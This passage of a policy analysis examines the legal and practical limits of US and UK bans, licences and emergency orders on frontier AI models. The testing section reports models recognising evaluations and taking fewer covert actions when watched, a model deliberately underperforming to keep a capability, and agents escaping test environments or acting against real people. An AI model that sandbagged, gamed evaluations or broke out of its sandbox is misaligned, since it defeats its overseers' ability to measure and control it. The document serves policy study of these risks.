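Mark and Scher also worry that an outright moratorium on development would come close to the kind of restraint the Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. That seems to overstate the risk for a criminal ban, because the courts distinguish between forbidding speech in advance and punishing a crime afterwards, and because a developer can train a model without publishing anything. An emergency order not to publish a particular model's weights would be much closer to the 1971 case, and the government would need specific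 evidence to defend it.

#### Retaliation

An otherwise lawful prohibition can still fail in court if officials use it to punish a critic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the test that the Pentagon failed in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

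Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on timing. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on Claude's use for two years and raised no security concern until the dispute became public. Its officials also kept negotiating for the product after labelling it a danger. The D.C. Circuit later reached the opposite result on the Pentagon's parallel exclusion of the company.

A court reviewing a stop order would look at similar evidence. Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that judges must learn to tell real security judgements from pretexts. The order most likely to survive would rest on a test result from before any public dispute between the government and the developer.

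### Agencies that stretch an old statute

Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

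The Commerce Department's inconsistency would be a problem in court. It restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June, but had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The Supreme Court considered a similar reversal in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). After a mass shooting in Las Vegas, federal officials had classified bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns, contrary to their earlier position. The Court held that the machine-gun statute did not cover bump stocks, regardless of how dangerous they were.

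*Loper Bright* is less useful against an export order than against an ordinary regulation, because it is based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to most export decisions. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims, which Congress can limit only with very clear language, according to a Lawfare analysis of Anthropic's dispute.

#### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress to make very important decisions. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a federal scheme for approving AI models would raise a major question, and they think the Defense Production Act is too risky a basis for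 such a scheme.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let a president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

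This may not help the government much, since the tariffs failed under the ordinary reading too. The ruling is less of a problem for a ban on cross-border AI services, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions but does not mention tariffs. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The statute would still limit the government's power over domestic training and informational materials.

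The government could also argue that a short order about one company's model is too small to be a major question. That is plausible for a single order, but less so if officials send one to every developer. Judges sometimes let officials use a security statute in a new way, as the D.C. Circuit did in September when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of that ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning.

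#### Delegation and new regulations

Clear permission from Congress would remove most of these problems, but a developer might then argue that Congress had delegated too much of its power. The Constitution allows Congress to delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute under this test since 1935, and in June 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three. A power to stop models that threaten mass casualties would almost certainly pass the test.

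An agency would still have to justify its rules. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a court can set aside a regulation if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. A computing threshold that was sensible when officials proposed it might look arbitrary a year later. White House review can add up to 90 days before an agency proposes a significant rule and up to 90 more before it issues the final version. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from that review.

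### Vagueness in a criminal ban

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves that for prosecutors to decide. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause was too vague because it required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was.

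The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar weakness. Nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows which traits "could lead to" one, so an engineer would face prison on the basis of a prediction about what a system's traits could lead to.

Supporters could reply that *Johnson* did not disturb the many laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did. A company whose conduct is plainly covered by a law also usually cannot challenge it for being unclear when applied to others. A developer that set out to build a system capable of overthrowing the government would have trouble arguing that it did not know the prohibition applied.

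Judges are also more likely to uphold a criminal law that requires intent. The American bill also covers recklessness, which gives less protection to someone who misjudges a new technology. Its sponsors could greatly improve its chances in court by limiting prison to intentional violations and letting developers ask officials for a ruling before they begin.

### Secret orders and due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving a person of liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Mark and Scher considered the due process risk to a licensing scheme negligible. Anthropic's later case in California showed that the risk can be serious for an order against one company.

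Before the government labels an organisation a security risk, it must normally give notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this rule from D.C. Circuit cases on terrorist groups and from that circuit's August 2026 case on Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. The government may act before taking these steps only if it shows a specific need for urgency, such as the risk that a suspect will move money abroad.

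The Pentagon had given Anthropic no such chance, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake. In a four-page memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not dispute, showed that the company cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found no constitutional violation in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts therefore disagree, at least in emphasis, about how far judges should trust the Pentagon's assessment.

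A stop order is easier to justify as urgent than a purchasing ban. In 1908 the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize food it believed was rotten without first holding a hearing, because people might eat the food in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let officials skip notice only in urgent cases and require them to offer a hearing soon afterwards. The Act's weakest point on due process is the delay before a developer could go to court.

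A developer could win its case too late to benefit, because a frontier model could be out of date before a court ruled on an order against it, and the court might leave the order in force until then. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while the case continued, describing the possible harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances.

### Compensation for a withheld or destroyed model

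The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer could claim the value of a model that officials had withheld or destroyed. If it succeeded, it would normally receive money rather than the right to release the model.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and the developer's unpublished weights probably qualify. When a regulation leaves property in the owner's hands, judges usually consider how much value the regulation destroyed, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took.

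Precedent mostly favours the government. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards from disease, without paying for the trees' value. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim by bump-stock owners whom officials had ordered to destroy or surrender the devices. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned the order in *Cargill* because the agency had lacked the authority to issue it.

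Delay alone is also a weak basis for a takings claim. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 45-day order looks safe by comparison. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more open to challenge because it has no fixed end. The claim for compensation would be strongest if officials seized a finished model and used it themselves.

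### Judicial review in the United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a developer would challenge the decision of the minister or regulator who applied it. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a court can at most declare that the statute violates a protected right, which leaves the statute in force until Parliament changes it.

#### Decisions beyond the statute

Ministers act unlawfully if they exceed the powers a statute gives them. The closest precedent for an improvised AI order is *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010). The Treasury had frozen terrorist suspects' assets under a 1946 Act that let ministers do whatever was "necessary or expedient" to carry out United Nations decisions. The Supreme Court quashed the freezing rules because such general words did not allow ministers to override basic rights.

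About two weeks later, Parliament passed a temporary Act restoring the asset freezes. A British government that lost a case over an AI order could do the same if it had a majority, whereas an American president would need both houses of Congress to agree.

Courts can also quash emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which count as secondary legislation for human rights purposes.

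#### Unfair and irrational decisions

*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) would be a developer's best precedent for challenging a prohibition in the UK. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond first and could not justify singling it out from other Iranian banks.

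A minister who halted one developer's model while an equally capable rival stayed on sale could lose for the same reason. Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could reproduce the most worrying result in June would therefore have mattered in a British court.

A developer can also argue that a decision was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have made it. This argument rarely succeeds in national security cases. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment company that ministers had ordered to sell a British broadband firm because of LetterOne's links to sanctioned Russians.

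#### Property and expression

The Human Rights Act protects a company's property and freedom of expression, but the government can limit both for good reasons such as national security. Judges ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the benefits justify the harm.

A harsh restriction without compensation can fail the last part of this test. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a salmon fisherman, Nigel Mott, after the Environment Agency cut his permitted catch by about 95 per cent without paying him. Judges defer more to the government on security and foreign policy. In July 2025 the same court upheld sanctions on the businessman Eugene Shvidler and, in a related case, the detention of a yacht belonging to someone else.

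Freedom of expression would matter most if a minister banned publishing model weights. The right covers receiving information as well as giving it, but no leading British case appears to decide whether it covers weights. A temporary order that left researchers with controlled access would be easier to defend than a permanent ban on all access.

#### Closed hearings

The government may not want to reveal how it learned that a model was dangerous. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can hear sensitive evidence without the developer or its lawyers present. A security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents the developer's interests, but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the developer.

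That is a serious handicap in a technical case, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can spot an error in a test. The Pentagon's memorandum contained such an error, and Anthropic could answer it only because it saw the document. AISI could reduce the problem by giving the developer its test results and keeping only intelligence sources secret.

### Four designs compared

The four designs below run from the greatest legal risk in the United States to the least.

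| Design | Main weakness in the US | Risk in the US | Risk in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under an old statute | Officials lack authority | High | High |
| Criminal ban on development | Vague definitions | High as drafted, moderate if narrowed | Low for the Act, moderate for forfeiture |
| Licensing before release | Prior restraint, arbitrary standards | Moderate | Low for the Act, moderate for refusals |
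| Statutory emergency order | Lack of notice, thin evidence | Low to moderate | Low for the Act, moderate for each order |

An order under an old statute is the easiest to challenge because a developer only has to show that Congress or Parliament never gave officials the power to issue it. The developer doesn't have to persuade a judge that models are speech or that the government is wrong about the danger. But the risk of a final judgment against them may not deter American officials, since the Commerce Department withdrew its June controls before any court ruled on them.

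A criminal ban faces more legal risk than licensing because courts examine criminal laws more strictly, and a vague definition could lead them to strike down a central part of the Act. A narrow offence of intentionally building a system to defeat the armed forces would be fairly safe. In Britain the ban itself would stand, but forcing the destruction of a data centre might lead a court to declare that the Act violated property rights.

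Licensing affects every developer, including those whose models are harmless, so more companies would have a reason to sue. The legal risk of licensing is lowest for hosted models and highest for open weights, which many people publish to share research. A statutory emergency order is the legally safest design because it rests on clear authority, applies to one model, expires, and requires evidence that a judge can eventually examine.

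A Supreme Court ruling on whether restrictions based on a model's dangerous capabilities are content-based would settle the most in the United States. A ruling that models are speech would settle less, because courts in the code cases accepted that code is speech and still upheld the restrictions. If the justices chose intermediate scrutiny, Congress could probably use licensing, emergency orders or a narrow ban. If they chose strict scrutiny, the government would need strong evidence about each model it wanted to keep off the market.

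## Whether a prohibition can be defined and enforced

Legislators can define a forbidden training run precisely by its size, but size is becoming a poorer guide to danger. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide, but they can't be run until the model exists, and a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe. Officials have a reasonable chance of finding a very large training run, and they can shut down a hosted model. They are much less likely to notice a company using a dangerous model internally, and they cannot recall published weights.

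### Three triggers for a prohibition

| Trigger | Earliest use | Dangerous models it could miss | Harmless models it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, distilled or heavily run models | Large models with no dangerous skills |
| Tested capability | Once there is a model, perhaps unfinished | Models whose abilities the tests fail to bring out | Models that do well on tests but give little real help |
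| An official's finding of risk | Any time, if there is evidence | Models the official hears about too late | Models the official misjudges or wants to punish |

#### Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models, that the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of training tokens (word fragments). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the weights.

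Take two invented models, each trained once on 20 trillion tokens:

- **500 billion parameters:** 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below a limit of 10²⁶.
- **1 trillion parameters:** 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above it.

The second developer could comply by cutting its data to 16 trillion tokens, but that might not make the model much less dangerous. The operation count also depends on the model's design, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token and the rule counts only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 200 billion at a time would need only 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations on the original data.

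Outsiders can rarely do this calculation accurately, because developers often keep the inputs secret. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a margin of error of about a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones about a factor of 31. A run confidently estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ could therefore be lawful or unlawful, so a prosecutor would need the company's own records.

The number of models above a given compute threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations, while the Epoch estimate that CSIS cites implies about 18. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A year later, Epoch's estimate was only three. If the number grows as projected, a regulator will want to raise the threshold to keep its workload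 manageable.

Better algorithms, however, make a compute limit less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10²⁶-operation model a year later with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but the problem he describes weakens the kind of rule he wants.

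Distillation can also produce a capable model whose own training compute is far below the limit. It lets a small model acquire much of a large model's ability, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. A law could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but it would then cover many small models that pose no danger. Fine-tuning also uses little compute, typically less than 1 per cent of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

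Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it runs, for instance by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a system that answers in one pass but only 10²⁴ in one that computes heavily at run time. In that case, a developer could stay a hundred times below a training limit and still build a system as capable as one above it.

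Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient by themselves. This seems right, since compute is a good basis for requiring developers to notify a regulator and test their models, but not for sending anyone to prison. Legislators could check how quickly a threshold is failing by having models on both sides of it take the same dangerous-capability tests. If several models far below the threshold did as well as those above it, legislators would have to lower it or stop relying on it.

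#### Tested capability

A capability test measures danger more directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The result still depends on the tester's skill, the tools the model has and how long it runs. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

An approval can also go out of date quickly. The US government reportedly approved Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, but researchers at Amazon bypassed some of its safeguards within days.

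Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models were less likely to take covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed those mentions, covert actions increased.

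Those experiments mostly tested models' behaviour rather than their skill. Apollo had already shown in December 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would deliberately do badly at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove that ability. The set-up was artificial, but a model that did the same in a test of weapons-related skills could score below a legal threshold.

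Testers look for such behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and this may be getting harder. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors told the prime minister there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

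Testing can be dangerous too. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most testing only around the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If a law had made release depend on those tests, AISI would have had to delay developers for weeks or approve models without fully testing them.

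A capability test is a good basis for restricting a model but a weak basis for certifying one as safe, because a high score is much stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has.

Researchers could check how reliable low scores on capability tests are by training some models to hide a known skill, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking independent testers to identify which ones are hiding it. If the testers reliably succeeded, regulators could put more trust in low scores.

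#### An official's finding

An official can consider compute, test results, incidents and intelligence together, and can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the statute passed. But developers can calculate compute more easily than they can predict an official's finding, and two officials might reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Before using the power, the government could test whether the statutory wording is precise enough. Separate panels could apply the wording to the same set of past and invented cases. If the panels often disagreed, the wording would be too loose.

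The three triggers work better together than separately. The law could require developers to notify the regulator when a model crosses a compute threshold and to strengthen safeguards after a worrying test result. An official could then halt the model if those safeguards proved inadequate. Developers below the compute threshold should still have to report dangerous test results, since otherwise models trained with less compute would avoid all three triggers.

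### Whether present systems would already be illegal

Critics of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act say that it would outlaw models already in use. They are right about some of its definitions.

**Matching people across a broad range of tasks.** In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or a leading expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Current models match or beat an average adult at many kinds of writing, coding and academic questions, so they would probably meet the definition if the comparison is with an average adult and those tasks count as a broad range. Developers could argue more strongly that their models fall outside the stricter wording reported by The Next Web, which requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks.

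No existing system is known to be able to disempower humanity. It would be hard to prove that a system could, because nobody can safely run a full test. A prosecutor would have to argue from smaller abilities, such as hacking and evading shutdown.

**Precursor traits.** The critics' case is strongest here, because a system would need only one of the listed traits. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems in July. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A prosecutor would cite that valuation as evidence that the agents "greatly accelerate" AI research, though it does not prove it.

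**Overcoming the British state.** ControlAI's draft bill is narrower, because it covers only systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the authorities. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the attackers had used AI tools. A prosecutor might argue that such tools can "get round" the government. The developer would answer that people planned the attack and that breaking into one department falls far short of overcoming the state. The developer would probably win, but the bill could easily specify whether it covers such tools.

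Supporters may reply that the bill is meant to cover present systems because some are already dangerous. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill a ban on much of today's frontier AI as well as on a future superintelligence. In January a British minister told the Lords that the definition of superintelligence was still under debate, according to Westminster Brief. Before Parliament or Congress votes, sponsors could resolve much of the dispute over their bills by publishing a list of tasks, stating which humans to compare a system with, and reporting how current models score.

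### Whether officials could find a breach

#### Large training runs

A frontier training run is hard to hide because of the hardware it needs. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of their top speed. The training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. By Epoch AI's method, which includes power for the rest of the servers and for cooling, the site would draw roughly 138 megawatts, about the average electricity use of 400,000 British homes.

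A grid operator would know about a site that large, and satellites could see it. A developer could instead use a tenth of the chips for about ten months. That site would draw only 14 megawatts and be easier to disguise as an ordinary data centre. The developer could also split the run between several sites. Barnett considers such distributed training one of the main threats to a compute limit, and companies continue to publish better methods for it.

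Power use shows that chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Devices that could distinguish these uses without exposing a company's secrets are still at an early stage, and Barnett thinks they must withstand attack by a national government. Until such devices are ready, inspectors would need to examine records of the work the chips did.

Officials could also enforce a prohibition by tracking advanced AI chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because a few factories make nearly all of them, but there are no reliable records of smuggled chips. Watching only the leading laboratories would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta perhaps another 15 per cent. More than half was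 elsewhere, much of it in cloud data centres that others can rent.

Cloud companies are useful record-keepers because large training customers are few and identifiable, and they rent chips for long periods. A cloud company could check who these customers are and report unusually large jobs. A developer with its own data centre would have to supply those records itself, and a dishonest one could falsify them.

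A government could test whether its inspectors can detect prohibited training runs. It could ask a developer to carry out several runs, some just above the limit and some disguised or split between sites, and see how many the inspectors found from chip, power and cloud records.

#### Internal use

Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of a few chips. A small group of employees could therefore keep using a prohibited model without noticeably changing the company's power use. Running thousands of agents at once would need much more computing power.

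Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and answering users, but a company's total would not show which model its staff were running. To find that out, officials would need access to internal logs, protection for whistleblowers and probably inspectors on site. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power stations.

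Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run, and found that 15 use technology that a major provider already has in production. This is encouraging where a company cooperates, but none was adequate against a capable state that controlled the computers, and a developer determined to deceive inspectors could defeat some of them. A second assessor checked seven of the 20 ratings and disagreed with two, so the ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

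#### Published weights

Nobody can recall published weights, partly because they are easy to copy and store. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model.

A government could still ban websites from distributing the weights and businesses from running them. This would reduce ordinary use, particularly by companies with a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a criminal from using a private copy.

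Seizing an unpublished model may not remove every copy either. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A court could order a developer to destroy its weights, but it could not be certain that no copy remained. This is a reason to stop a dangerous training run early, even though the evidence of danger is weakest then.

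### Developers outside the country

The UK government says a British ban would be futile because most frontier developers are abroad, but how far that is true depends on what Parliament bans.

| Situation | Ban on release in the UK | Ban on training in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer sells a hosted model to British customers | Covers the sale | No effect |
| An American developer uses a model internally in the US | No effect | No effect |
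| A London team trains a model on foreign servers | No effect until release in the UK | Covers it if the law counts the team's work |
| A developer trains in the UK and sells only abroad | No effect | Covers the training |
| A Chinese developer publishes weights online | Covers British businesses that distribute or sell it | No effect |

A ban on release would be the more useful of the two. Most large developers want British customers, and many have British offices or assets that a court could reach. Some users would get round a block with a foreign account or a virtual private network, but businesses and public services mostly would not. The ban would protect Britain much better against accidents in its hospitals and banks than against attackers overseas.

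A UK ban on training could affect Google DeepMind, but it would create a strong incentive to move the work abroad. The servers are often already overseas, and a company could transfer its researchers to another office. The United States could enforce a ban much more easily because American data centres hold most of the world's AI chips. A developer leaving the US would have to find equivalent capacity elsewhere, and the US government could refuse to license chip exports to the new site.

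Parliament could extend a prohibition to conduct overseas. The Bribery Act 2010 lets British prosecutors charge a foreign company over bribery abroad if it does part of its business in the UK. A similar AI offence could cover an American developer with a London office. The offence would be hard to enforce if the company closed that office. The US would normally extradite an executive only if the conduct was also a serious crime there.

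Chinese open-weight models can limit what a prohibition in either country achieves. Halting an American model does little if a free Chinese one already has the same dangerous ability. Anthropic made this argument about Kimi K2.7 when it defended Fable 5. If the American model is substantially more capable, a halt can still delay attackers, at least until an open model catches up. Officials could compare the two models by running identical tests on both before issuing an order.

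The other dispute is whether compulsory testing would drive developers out of the UK. The UK has reason to worry, since researchers warned MPs in July that it cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). But that warning also weakens the argument for avoiding regulation, because the UK could lose access even if it imposes no requirements on developers. Ministers could get better evidence by introducing a narrow testing duty and recording which releases companies delayed or withheld, and why.

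### What an international agreement would add

An international agreement could deal with relocation and foreign competition, which no national law can do alone. Barnett describes a regime in which governments ban training above a compute limit, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

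The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but a better training algorithm may be known only to a few people. Military data centres are another obstacle. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted inspections despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to count than copies of software, so an AI treaty would have to concentrate on chips and large training runs.

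Existing international arrangements are much weaker. In January, a minister told Parliament that the UK coordinates a network of countries working on AI testing and had helped shape two UN initiatives and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, according to Parallel Parliament. None of these prohibits a dangerous frontier model. Ten other countries have bodies similar to AISI, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These bodies could eventually supply some of the inspectors.

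Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The UK then hopes to agree the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. G20 declarations need consensus and are political, so the compact would not be a binding prohibition even if every member accepted it.

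Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the US and China. US support will be difficult to get because, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports, the White House opposes global governance of AI. Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome that his bill to ban superintelligence may not by itself produce an agreement.

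Even with a treaty, Parliament would have to legislate, because treaties do not change British law until Parliament enacts them. The UK needed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, to give effect to the global ban on those weapons. Britain could pass a law now giving inspectors access to its data centres, and would then have a working system to show other governments. The United States and China could test their willingness to accept verification by each letting the other inspect one civilian data centre.
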